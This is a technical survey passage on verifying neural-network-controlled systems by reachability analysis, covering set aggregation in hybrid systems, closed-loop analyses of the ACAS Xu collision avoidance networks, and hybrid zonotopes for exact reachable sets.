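Hybrid systems can branch heavily without any neural network. If a set overlaps a switching condition for several time steps, each step sends another star into the new mode. Duggirala and Bak (2019) point out in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems* that with m stars per switch, there are on the order of m^η stars after η switches. Most tools therefore use aggregation, which merges the stars that enter the same mode. The merged set can contain unreachable states, which can trigger switches that no real trajectory makes.

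Duggirala and Bak's algorithm merges stars first and separates them only where necessary. It marks every merged star. If a set that descends from one touches the unsafe region, the algorithm returns to a merged star on the path that led there, divides its original stars into two groups, merges each group separately and recomputes what follows. It repeats this until the overlap disappears or a set with no merging in its history touches the unsafe region. This contact is a real violation, so the verdict is exact at the time steps analysed.

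To merge stars, the algorithm mostly encloses them with inequalities in a few chosen directions. This takes one linear program per star and direction, and the results can be reused when the algorithm splits the group. A graph records when sets reach a switching condition or the unsafe region, so the algorithm recomputes the sets only for those times.

Their first test is a spacecraft approaching a satellite. Its propulsion may fail at any time within r units of time 70, after which it must stay at least five metres from the satellite as it drifts past. With a limit of one minute per run, the established tool SpaceEx handled r = 30 using convex hulls and about r = 55 using partial aggregation. The new method handled the full r = 70 with each of three step sizes. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because SpaceEx also covers the time between steps. The new method does not, so a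 fast-moving set could pass through the unsafe region unnoticed.

The second test is a gearbox in which a sleeve may bounce off a gear several times before it engages. With the initial set used in a tool competition, every trajectory bounced in the same sequence. Duggirala and Bak used an initial set with 250 times that area. Since this problem has no unsafe region, they separated a merged star whenever it could reach more than one switching condition.

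| Merging strategy | Time (s) | Separations |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen directions, separating the latest merges first | 17.6 | 52 |
| Chosen directions, separating the earliest merges first | 11.2 | 35 |
| Boxes, separating the earliest merges first | 10.2 | 38 |
| Convex hulls | over 60 | – |
| No separation | over 60 | – |

Separating the earliest merges first takes less work, probably because an early error causes later ones. Boxes were slightly faster than the chosen directions despite needing more separations, since their linear programs are simpler. The convex hulls timed out because exact hulls of stars are bulky. The method found a worst case with seven bounces that 100 random simulations had missed.

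Without separation, the merged sets grew at every bounce until the sleeve seemed able to bounce forever, so merging added branches instead of removing them. Frehse (2015) had warned in *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* that accumulated approximation error can cause a state explosion or prevent an analysis from terminating.

Later work has refined how sets are merged. *Dynamics-aware subspace identification for decomposed aggregation in the reachability analysis* (2020) reports reachable sets up to ten times more accurate than with standard principal component analysis, which picks directions from the spread of the data, but its method takes more computation. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares removing only redundant branches, which adds no error, with a greedier method that adds some error. Over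 90 steps and six settings, greedy merging saved 13 to 41 percent of the time, but the largest reachable sets were 33 to 46 percent larger.

Merging and separating would not repair Jiang's analysis on its own, because separation can at best recover the original branches, which already contain the impossible states. But if the analysis first cuts each range where the controller switches, even crude merging works for the thermostat. If the controller follows the switching rule exactly, one merged range per mode, or two intervals per step, is enough to prove the thermostat safe for an unlimited time. The heater-off range starts every step above 18 degrees and the heater-on range starts below 22, so the limits of 17.12 and 22.39 still hold.

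## Aircraft collision avoidance with the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looks up its advice in tables with 120 million grid points. Engineers reduced the tables to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too large for certified avionics, and then trained neural networks of a few megabytes to approximate them. Like the thermostat's network, the 45 ACAS Xu networks choose from a short list of commands, but each command also determines which network runs next.

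The system issues advisories to the remote pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, on how to avoid another, the intruder. There are five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the two speeds. The network returns a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

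Two further values select the network: the last advisory, with five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine. Network 5,7, for example, runs after a strong right advisory when about 60 seconds of vertical separation remain. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the loop uses only networks 1,1 to 5,1. The loop is safe if it never leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

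### One call can produce 70,631 stars

Most published work on these networks examines single network evaluations. For example, Property 3, from a standard list of ten, requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. These inputs make up about one forty-millionth of the networks' operating range.

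In the appendix to the 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues list results for all 45 networks. One column, headed N_p, appears only for the exact star method. They do not define it, but it is almost certainly the number of stars in the output set. The run time rises with it, and for every network with more than 10,000 it comes to between three and six milliseconds per star. Six of the networks show the range:

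| Network | Output stars | Exact time (s) | Approximate star | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,7 | 88 | 1.81 | safe | 0.34 |
| 5,5 | 1,305 | 5.59 | safe | 1.06 |
| 3,3 | 7,848 | 30.29 | safe | 1.76 |
| 5,1 | 9,461 | 29.50 | uncertain | 1.47 |
| 2,1 | 16,179 | 54.05 | uncertain | 1.79 |
| 1,1 | 70,631 | 398.50 | uncertain | 1.89 |

Network 5,5 is the median. The networks have the same architecture and received the same input set, so the 800-fold difference between the first row and the last comes entirely from their weights. The largest count is far below the upper bound of 2^300, about 10^90. For property 4, where the ownship is catching up with a slower intruder straight ahead, the counts range from 157 to 19,143.

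The paper's legend defines SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe, but in the text Tran and colleagues count the UNSAT networks as proved safe. The text is right, because verification tools search for an input that violates the property, and UNSAT is the usual term for a proof that none exists. The exact method therefore proved 42 of the 45 networks safe on each property. The three exceptions are networks (1,7), (1,8) and (1,9). Their violations are harmless because these networks are used when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, and the original definition of both properties excludes them.

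The approximate star method proved 29 of the 45 networks safe on property 3 and 32 on property 4. It took 52 and 19 seconds in total, compared with 1,371 and 470 seconds for the exact method. On property 3, it was inconclusive for all nine networks with more than 8,000 exact stars but for only four of the 33 safe networks with fewer, so it tended to fail where the exact method was slowest. A network with many exact stars can still be easy for another method. The same appendix reports that an abstract-domain method, which estimates each neuron's range by tracing it back through earlier layers, proved network 1,1 safe in 1.96 seconds.

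Verifying single network calls is still a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, which cover four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which they apply, using a method without star sets. These proofs don't show that the aircraft will avoid each other, because that depends on how they move and on what the system advises next.

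### What a second call could cost

If a second call split each of the 70,631 stars from network 1,1 into another 70,631, it would produce about five billion stars. At 398.5 seconds per input star, this would take 326 days, and a third call would take about 63,000 years.

This calculation only shows the scale of the problem. The aircraft in property 3 are less than a second from passing each other, so another network call would come too late to matter. The exact loop algorithm also does not apply directly. The networks take distances and angles as inputs, and these are nonlinear functions of the aircraft's positions, so a star of positions does not become a star of network inputs.

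Even without those obstacles, the real number of stars would probably be much lower. Network 1,1 never advises clear of conflict on this set, so the second call would go to one of networks 2,1 to 5,1, which produced fewer stars. Using their run times on the same inputs reduces the estimate to between 7 and 44 days. Each star is also much smaller than the initial set and crosses zero at fewer neurons. If the number of pieces grew like (NK)^n, as estimated in the first section, a second call would multiply the number of stars by 2^5 = 32 for five uncertain inputs. That would give about 2.3 million stars and take three and a half hours.

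A more important saving comes from the short list of commands. As with the thermostat, only the chosen command affects the next step, so the analysis need not carry over the splits inside the network. If the whole initial set receives one advisory, the analysis can discard all 70,631 pieces and continue with the initial set, without adding any unreachable states. It needs more than one set only if different states receive different advisories. Each step can then produce up to five branches, however many neurons the networks have, although the states that receive one advisory might not form a convex set.

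### Joining boxes up to a fixed cap

Five branches per step still allow 5^20, or about 10^14, branches after twenty steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Arthur Clavière and three colleagues, puts a fixed cap on this number. The analysis keeps a list of boxes, each labelled with the current advisory. For each box, it bounds the motion of the aircraft over the next second and uses ReluVal, a tool based on interval arithmetic, to find the possible next advisories.

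While the list is longer than the cap, the algorithm finds the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest and replaces them with their interval hull. Hybrid systems tools also merge stars that enter the same mode to limit their number. The cap cannot be lower than the number of advisories, because boxes with different advisories must stay separate. Clavière and colleagues set it to this minimum of five, so twenty steps involve at most 100 boxes, and the work grows linearly with the number of steps.

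If two advisories are possible, the analysis passes the whole box to both branches, as in Jiang's thermostat. The excess is smaller here only if the boxes are small, and Clavière and colleagues start with very small boxes.

Clavière and colleagues considered two aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder can enter from any point on a circle 8,000 feet around the ownship, with any heading that takes it inside. No single convex set can represent these starting positions, because a convex set that contains the circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. They therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs and the headings for each arc into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 cells. If the analysis could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, at most twice.

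Clavière and colleagues proved 90.3 percent of the initial set safe until the intruder left the circle, which took about 12 days on two 12-core processors. Intruders approaching diagonally from the front left or front right were the hardest. They proved about 75 percent of these cases safe, and the analysis took about 50 times as long as for most other directions. The remaining 9.7 percent may be safe too. They report no run with a higher cap, so we can't tell how much of the unproved part is due to the joining. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in an unproved cell.

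Irfan, Julian and colleagues also analysed a closed loop with ReluVal, for ACAS sXu. This variant for small drones has smaller networks.

### Cutting the stars where the advisory changes

The exact method does not need a cap if the branches stop multiplying on their own. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested this with two star-based tools in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They designed ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned, including a head-on approach, an intruder catching up from behind and several approaches from the side. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and the system issues a new advisory every two seconds.

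nnenum, the tool that could handle the larger initial sets, splits a star when more than one advisory is possible. It also splits a star when an angle passes from π to −π, since the networks accept only angles within this range. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that the splitting slowed down by itself. Each split leaves smaller stars, which are less likely to straddle another boundary between advisories. Smaller stars also make the linear approximation of the aircraft's motion more accurate. nnenum could therefore follow every branch to the end of each encounter, with the ownship's starting position varying by 5,000 feet in either direction along one axis and by 200 feet along the other.

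With NNV, they varied the starting position by only 100 feet in each direction, an area a hundred times smaller. They also started each analysis shortly before the first turn to reduce the work. NNV over-approximates the motion using a nonlinear model with nine state variables. It records which set each new one came from, to limit the number of sets. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that NNV splits a set when several advisories are possible, but their printed algorithm passes the whole state set to the next step.

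This did not always keep the number of sets down. When the intruder approached from directly behind, the sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory, and the analysis finished only after they removed the uncertainty along one axis. They attribute the problem to the plant model and the over-approximation. The intruder's position may also matter, because its direction jumps from π to −π directly behind the ownship.

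Both tools found all ten encounters safe. The description of nnenum mentions no bound on the error of its linear approximation, although Bak and Tran later classified the method as sound. The 2021 paper gives no star counts and describes nnenum's analysis time only as "reasonable", so we don't know how many branches the tool followed.

In the later journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) compare their results with those of Clavière and colleagues. In the seven encounters with an approach from the side, the stars proved the whole region safe, while the boxes proved only 75 percent safe. The comparison favours the stars because Clavière and colleagues covered every heading that takes the intruder into the circle, whereas each of the ten encounters has one heading and one pair of speeds.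 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the ten encounters do not cover the full range of conditions.

### Working backwards from a collision

A forward analysis has to follow every encounter that ends safely, and most do. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) instead starts from the collisions and computes which earlier states could have led to them. The collision zone covers about 1/15,000 of the area in which the system is active.

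They also change the controller slightly, so that it rounds the state to a grid before each network call, for instance to the nearest cell of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in one cell then receive the same advisory, which a single run of the network determines. The analysis never has to split a set at a neuron, so it works for networks of any size and type. The number of sets depends on the number of cells instead of the number of activation patterns.

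Each backward step begins with a star of states and the advisory that led to them. With a fixed turn rate and constant speeds, the aircraft's positions and velocity components follow linear equations, so one matrix maps the star exactly to the states one second earlier. The algorithm lists the grid cells that this earlier star overlaps. For each of the five possible previous advisories, it runs the corresponding network on every listed cell. If the network returns the required advisory for all of them, the star stays whole. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the star along the cell boundaries and keeps only the parts for which the network returns that advisory.

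If no part remains, the branch ends, because the system would have advised something else and the collision cannot happen this way. If a branch reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the collision is possible from a permitted start. The cuts can produce more pieces than necessary. In Bak and Tran's example, a star overlaps nine cells, eight of which return the right advisory. Their algorithm continues with eight pieces, although three convex pieces would be enough.

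They first tried to prove safety for all speeds and headings, with and without a difference in altitude. This required dividing the collision states into 1,267,200 starting partitions. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Because the grid changes the controller, they replayed the starting states with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. The ACAS Xu networks are therefore unsafe even if the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once and the intruder flies straight.

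In one of these collisions, a slow ownship gets its first advisory too late to avoid a fast intruder. In another, the ownship is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before impact, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

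Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so the next analysis restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. It proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes and taking no more than 63 seconds on any one of them. The proof cannot extend to much lower speeds, because the original networks allowed a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

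The proof applies to the controller with rounding, so an aircraft would need to use the same rounding for the proof to cover it. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, fast enough to cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. The proof still rules out many of these crossings, because it covers all starting distances, and a slightly different distance would often put a check inside the zone. Neither limitation affects the collisions found by replaying the original networks.

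Bak and Tran compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with networks half as wide. For fixed speeds, the earlier analysis took 227 processor hours and 74 million partitions. Bak and Tran's method took 60.6 seconds and 38,400 partitions to prove that the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounding, were safe at the same speeds. If all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, it used about two processor hours, roughly a hundredth as many. The earlier method can also allow for sensor errors and delayed pilots, which Bak and Tran exclude.

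Random testing rarely finds such collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran needed about 88,000 simulations per collision on average, and when the altitudes differed, a batch of 1.5 million usually found none. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1 feet per second. Collisions this rare are consistent with the proof by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that ten selected encounters are safe.

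### Closed-loop work after 2022

No complete closed-loop proof for the original ACAS Xu networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Because of the collisions, such a proof is possible only with restricted operating conditions or a changed system. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a set of closed-loop ACAS Xu problems for other tools and used random simulations to estimate how close each problem is to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

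The ARCH competition uses a smaller related system, VerticalCAS, which advises the pilot to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues describe nine networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and again the last advisory selects the next network. The loop can branch even if the advisory is certain, because after a "clear of conflict" advisory the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and a proof has to cover all of them.

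*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses safety over unlimited time without computing reachable sets step by step. It builds on an earlier proof, independent of any network, about which vertical manoeuvres keep the aircraft safe. The analysis then only has to check that a single network call always chooses one of these manoeuvres. Because no set passes from one step to the next, sets cannot multiply.

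*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) brings back part of the lookup tables for the horizontal and vertical systems. A verification tool divides the input space into boxes and checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box agree with the table. The system can then use the table wherever they might disagree. Controllers that are constant on each cell, as in Bak and Tran's rounding, have also spread beyond aircraft. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that such controllers make closed-loop reachability much more scalable, and uses failed multi-step safety proofs to work out how to repair them.

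## Hybrid zonotopes: one set with binary variables in place of many stars

An exact star analysis lists every piece, and merging shortens the list but adds states the loop may never reach. A hybrid zonotope describes the exact union as a single set, without listing its pieces, by using some variables that can take only two values. Trevor Bird and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for systems that mix continuous motion with logical switches, and other researchers soon applied it to loops with ReLU controllers. For these loops, the description can grow linearly with the number of neurons and control steps, but answering a question about the set can still take exponential work.

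### Factors that take only two values

A hybrid zonotope consists of all points

c + Gξ + Hβ  with  Rξ + Sβ = t.

The vector c is the centre. The columns of G are the continuous generators, and their weights ξ, called factors, each range from −1 to 1. The columns of H are the binary generators, whose factors β can only be −1 or 1. The equalities restrict which factor values can occur together.

Fixing all the binary factors leaves a constrained zonotope, which is convex and differs from a star mainly in using equalities where a star uses inequalities. Adding a slack factor to an inequality turns it into an equality, so any bounded star can be written in this form. There are 2^b ways to fix b binary factors, so one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^b convex pieces, or fewer if some combinations can't satisfy the equalities.

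One test in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) starts from a set with centre (2.5, 0), continuous generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and one binary generator (0.25, 0). This set is two squares, one centred at (2.25, 0), where the binary factor is −1, and the other at (2.75, 0), where it is 1. A second binary generator, (0, 1), would turn the two squares into four.

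### The bent line as a single set

The bent line of Loop 3 in the hand-worked examples, from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), is also the graph of a ReLU with inputs p between −1 and 1. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, describe such a graph with four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equalities. For this range, their formula becomes

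p = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/2,  q = (1 + ξ₁)/2,

ξ₁ + ξ₂ = ξ₃ + ξ₄ + 2β,  1 + ξ₁ = ξ₃ + β.

If β = 1, the last equality gives ξ₃ = ξ₁ and the other gives ξ₂ = ξ₄ + 2. Factors stay between −1 and 1, so ξ₂ must be 1 and ξ₄ must be −1. Then p = q = (1 + ξ₁)/2, which is the sloping part of the ReLU graph, where the neuron is on. If β = −1, the last equality becomes ξ₃ = ξ₁ + 2, so ξ₁ = −1 and q = 0. Then p = (ξ₂ − 1)/2, which runs from −1 to 0, and the neuron is off.

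The equations come from a geometric construction. Without the equalities, the formulas for p and q describe a parallelogram that has both parts of the bent line as edges. Ortiz and colleagues take two shifted copies of this parallelogram, each touching the original along a different one of these edges, and use the binary factor to choose between them. The original and the chosen copy intersect only along their shared edge.

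### One control step

For a whole network with N neurons, Ortiz and colleagues combine N such graphs and add one equality per neuron to connect its input to the previous layer. The resulting set contains each input x in a chosen range, paired with the network's output f(x). It has 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equalities, plus one continuous generator per network input in their worked examples.

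A control step then takes two operations. First, n equalities, one per state variable, require the network's input to equal the state in the current reachable set. This leaves pairs (x, u) in which u is the network's command for x. Then the matrix [A B] maps each pair to the next state Ax + Bu. The old factors remain in the description, as predicate variables do in a star, so every reached state stays linked to its starting state. Each step reuses the same network graph with a fresh copy of its factors.

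By their formula, K steps add 4KN continuous generators, KN binary generators and K(n + 3N) equalities. Consider a controller with 20 neurons, two state variables and a box as the initial set. The table shows the size after ten steps, next to the three small loops:

| Loop after ten steps | Stars | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons, two state variables | at most about 10^60 | 802 | 200 | 620 |
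| Loop 1 | 1,024 | 41 | 10 | 40 |
| Loop 2 | 2 | 41 | 10 | 40 |
| Loop 3 | 2 | 41 | 10 | 50 |

Hybrid zonotopes help in Loop 1, where ten binary factors replace 1,024 stars. In Loops 2 and 3, two stars are enough for any number of steps, but the hybrid zonotope gains a binary factor at every step because the neuron's input crosses zero each time. After ten steps, all 1,024 combinations of these factors are feasible, because a neuron with input zero counts as both on and off, but 1,022 of those in Loop 2 describe only the state x = 0.

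The hybrid zonotope can therefore be larger than the list of stars it replaces. Ortiz and colleagues trained a controller with hidden layers of eight and four neurons to imitate model predictive control of a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration is the command. They started from a square of states with sides of 0.5 and ran five steps. The resulting hybrid zonotope has 60 binary factors, but only eight of the 2^60 combinations of their values satisfy the equalities. Eight stars in two variables, each with at most 64 inequalities, would describe the same set.

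They compare hybrid zonotopes with star methods only in words, and only on worst-case growth. In star methods, the number of stars can grow exponentially. They write that the number of binary variables does, but stars have none. The braking car is a more practical comparison. Its two networks together have 160 hidden neurons, so fifty steps would add 8,000 binary factors if every neuron received one at each step. The run times of the exact star analysis suggested that it might have needed only a few dozen stars.

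### Where the difficulty goes

Constructing a hybrid zonotope takes little more than copying and multiplying matrices. Checking safety requires determining whether it shares a point with the unsafe region. Zhang and Xu add equalities that place a point in both sets, then minimise the largest absolute value among the continuous factors. If the minimum exceeds 1, no permitted factors satisfy the equalities, so the sets do not meet. This minimisation is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables are restricted to integers or to two values.

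Solvers usually start by letting each binary factor take any value between −1 and 1. A linear program then checks whether the resulting set, called the convex relaxation, intersects the unsafe region. If it doesn't, the loop is safe at that step. Otherwise the solver picks a binary factor, sets it to −1 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves each branch the same way. It drops any branch whose linear program has no solution.

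Fixing a factor has the same effect as splitting a star at a crossing neuron, so in the worst case the solver visits on the order of 2^b branches. An exponential worst case is expected, because reachability is already NP-hard for a single network call. But a solver can fix the neurons in any order and skip splits that do not affect the answer, whereas the star algorithm makes every split before it checks the unsafe region.

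In Loop 1, with tight input ranges, the relaxation after ten steps is the interval [0, 1], so the solver can rule out a state above 1 without fixing any binary factors. To find every starting state that leads to x ≥ 0.9, the solver has to go through all 1,024 combinations, because each one contributes. A list of stars also has an advantage when there are many questions, because the slow computation of the list happens only once. Each further question then needs one linear program per star, while a mixed-integer solver may have to restart its search.

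The input range used for each neuron affects the search considerably. For the bent line, relaxing β gives the triangle of the approximate star, which allows outputs up to 0.5 when the input is 0. If the formula instead covers inputs from −10 to 10 while the actual inputs still lie between −1 and 1, the exact set is the same, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 5 at input 0, so a solver can rule out fewer branches early.

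Computing exact ranges takes a lot of computation, because each neuron needs two mixed-integer programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu instead use CROWN, a fast method that bounds a neuron's input with linear functions of the network's input. CROWN may return a range that is too wide, but the reachable set is still exact. At worst, the wide range adds an unnecessary binary factor to the set.

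### Forward sets over one and two steps

In Zhang and Xu's 2022 algorithm, the set's description still grew exponentially with the number of crossing neurons, not yet linearly. The algorithm split the set at each crossing neuron, as the star algorithm does, and then joined the two halves into one hybrid zonotope. Each half kept its own copy of all earlier factors, so a set with b binary factors became one with 2b + 1. A set that started with none would have 1,023 after ten crossing neurons. Their tests covered only one or two control steps.

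On a double integrator with a three-layer network, they computed two steps from the pair of squares described above. The error column gives the relative excess in size over the exact set at the last step:

| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Linear programming | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Linear programming, initial set divided | 2.297 | 0.23 |
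| Semidefinite programming | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programming, initial set divided | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

The list of constrained zonotopes is the closest method here to a star analysis, and the hybrid zonotope took about half as long. The starting set may have favored the hybrid zonotope, since the list has to represent the two squares separately. But the ratio was similar for a vehicle model with four state variables that started from a single box, where one step took 0.062 seconds with the hybrid zonotope and 0.110 seconds with the list.

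Checking the double integrator against a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds with one mixed-integer program per step, compared with 0.063 seconds for the linear programs the list required. Zhang and Xu used Gurobi for the mixed-integer programs and MOSEK for the linear ones, so part of the difference may come from the software. Two steps are also too few to show how either method behaves over longer runs.

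### Backward sets over five and fifty steps

About five months later, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) avoided the exponential growth in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* by describing each neuron's graph once instead of splitting the whole set. Their formula needs six continuous factors, one binary factor and five equalities per neuron, slightly more than the formula by Ortiz and colleagues, who worked in parallel.

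A backward set contains the states that lead to a target. Each backward step computes one by keeping the pairs (x, u) in the network graph whose next state Ax + Bu lies in the current target, then dropping u. If the target is the unsafe region, the loop is safe for K steps exactly when the initial set does not intersect any of the K backward sets.

In one test, a network with a single hidden layer of 12 neurons replaced the equations of a damped pendulum. Zhang and colleagues computed fifty backward sets in 0.891 seconds. Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching, which works through the activation regions and lists the polyhedra explicitly, took 69.8 seconds to produce the same sets. The hybrid zonotopes are less ready to use, however, because answering a question about them still requires a solver, and the fiftieth has 600 binary factors. The fifth has 60 binary factors, but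 only 31 combinations of their values are feasible, each corresponding to one polyhedron.

In the second test, querying the sets took much longer than building them. The system was again a double integrator, and its controller had hidden layers of ten and five neurons, plus two more ReLUs that limit the command to between −1 and 1. Building five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, but solving the five mixed-integer programs that proved the loop safe took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. The fifth set has 85 binary factors.

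Zhang and colleagues used the range −400 to 400 for every neuron, although the states were limited to between −40 and 40. This made the relaxation very loose, and tighter ranges might have shortened the search. The exact sets affected the verdict, since two over-approximating methods based on linear programs produced false alarms on the same loop.

Neither these tests nor those of Ortiz and colleagues include a star tool, and Ortiz and colleagues report no run times. It is therefore unclear for which loops a mixed-integer solver would be faster than a list of stars. The examples are also much smaller than the braking and cruise control loops.

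### Removing and relaxing binary factors

Some binary factors can take only one value because the neuron is on, or off, over the whole reachable set. Substituting that value moves the factor's generator into the centre c and its column of S into the right-hand side t, without changing the set. A solver can test a factor by checking whether −1 and 1 are each feasible. Other factors may vary but depend completely on one another. Zhang and Xu describe an existing method that examines the feasible combinations and removes redundant factors of this kind. Three binary factors would in principle be enough to label the eight pieces in the example of Ortiz and colleagues, but one has to find the eight combinations first.

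Any further reduction changes the set. Zhang and Xu turn a chosen number of binary factors into continuous ones, which gives an over-approximation. They can also solve one equality for a continuous factor and delete both. The equality still holds, but the deleted factor no longer has to stay between −1 and 1. The algorithm picks the factor whose deletion adds the least error, measured by how far new points can lie from the original set.

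Zhang and Xu present as a theorem that making all the binary factors of their reachable sets continuous gives the convex hull. This is true for a union of two convex sets, but it can fail when later neurons cut the set again. Suppose two identical neurons output ReLU(p) for p between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, so the exact set is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is its own convex hull. After the algorithm processes the first neuron, the exact set is a bent line and its relaxation is a triangle. Cutting the triangle where the second neuron's input is zero leaves points outside the hull of the cut line, including one that gives the outputs 0.5 and 0, which two identical neurons can never produce. The relaxation is still a valid over-approximation, but it is looser than the convex hull.

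*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) calls a hybrid zonotope sharp if its relaxation equals its convex hull, and notes that different descriptions of the same set can relax differently, as with the wide and narrow input ranges for the bent line. According to *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026), affine maps and sums of sets preserve sharpness, but the intersection that connects one set to another does not. The closed-loop construction of Ortiz and colleagues uses this intersection at every step, so a sharp description of each neuron does not guarantee a sharp description of the loop. The relaxation can become looser with more steps, which leaves more branches for the solver.

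### A fixed budget of binary factors

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* gives binary factors only to crossing neurons and lets the user limit the number of these factors. For a neuron with input range [l, u], the triangle around the ReLU graph has area −lu/2. The algorithm ranks the crossing neurons from all layers and time steps by this area, keeps the exact graphs of those with the largest triangles, and replaces the other graphs with their triangles. A neuron with range [−1, 1] scores 0.5, and one with range [−0.1, 1] scores 0.05. The ranking is a heuristic, since a small error early in the loop could grow later, but the result always contains the exact set. Raising the limit can only shrink the result, which is exact once the limit covers every crossing neuron.

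Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. One recurrent network, which carries internal values from step to step, replaced the carts' equations, and another imitated a model predictive controller. The networks had four and eight hidden units. From a small box of starting states, they computed the sets at time steps 2 to 5, with 3, 5, 6 and 9 crossing neurons. The last set therefore needed nine binary factors, whereas giving one to every hidden unit at each of the four updates would have required at least 48. With a limit of two, the sets were visibly larger than the exact ones. The paper gives no solver times and does not compare the method with stars. The exact sets describe the trained model of the carts, not the original equations.

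The same construction keeps each starting state paired with the state it reaches. Restricting the pairs to an initial set gives forward sets, and restricting them to an unsafe region gives backward ones. For a safety proof, Zhang and Xu recommend the forward direction because the initial set is usually small and few neurons cross zero on it. Backward analysis must start with a much larger region of possible starting states. It is mainly used to find all the unsafe starting states after a proof has failed.

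### Nonlinear plants and unlimited time

Exact stars and the basic hybrid zonotope step both require a linear plant, but binary factors can also select a piece of an approximated nonlinear function. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables. A pendulum's update, for example, needs a sine, a cosine and a product. They approximate each function in pieces, such as a sine between −4 and 4 with 20 line segments, and enclose the approximation error.

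Siefert and colleagues combine these pieces with the controller's graph into one set of possible transitions and reuse it at every step. The memory for the reachable sets still grows linearly with time, but the sets are over-approximations. Their examples include an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and a vertical collision avoidance system that combines networks with logical rules. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) similarly extends the backward method to nonlinear plants.

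Linear growth in the number of steps still has no upper limit, so a proof for unlimited time needs a condition for stopping the computation. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, use such a condition for a spacecraft that approaches a target in orbit. The controller is a stored table of affine rules, computed in advance from an optimisation problem, rather than a neural network. A hybrid zonotope can represent the optimality conditions of this problem and propagate the closed-loop set exactly, with memory that grows linearly with the horizon.

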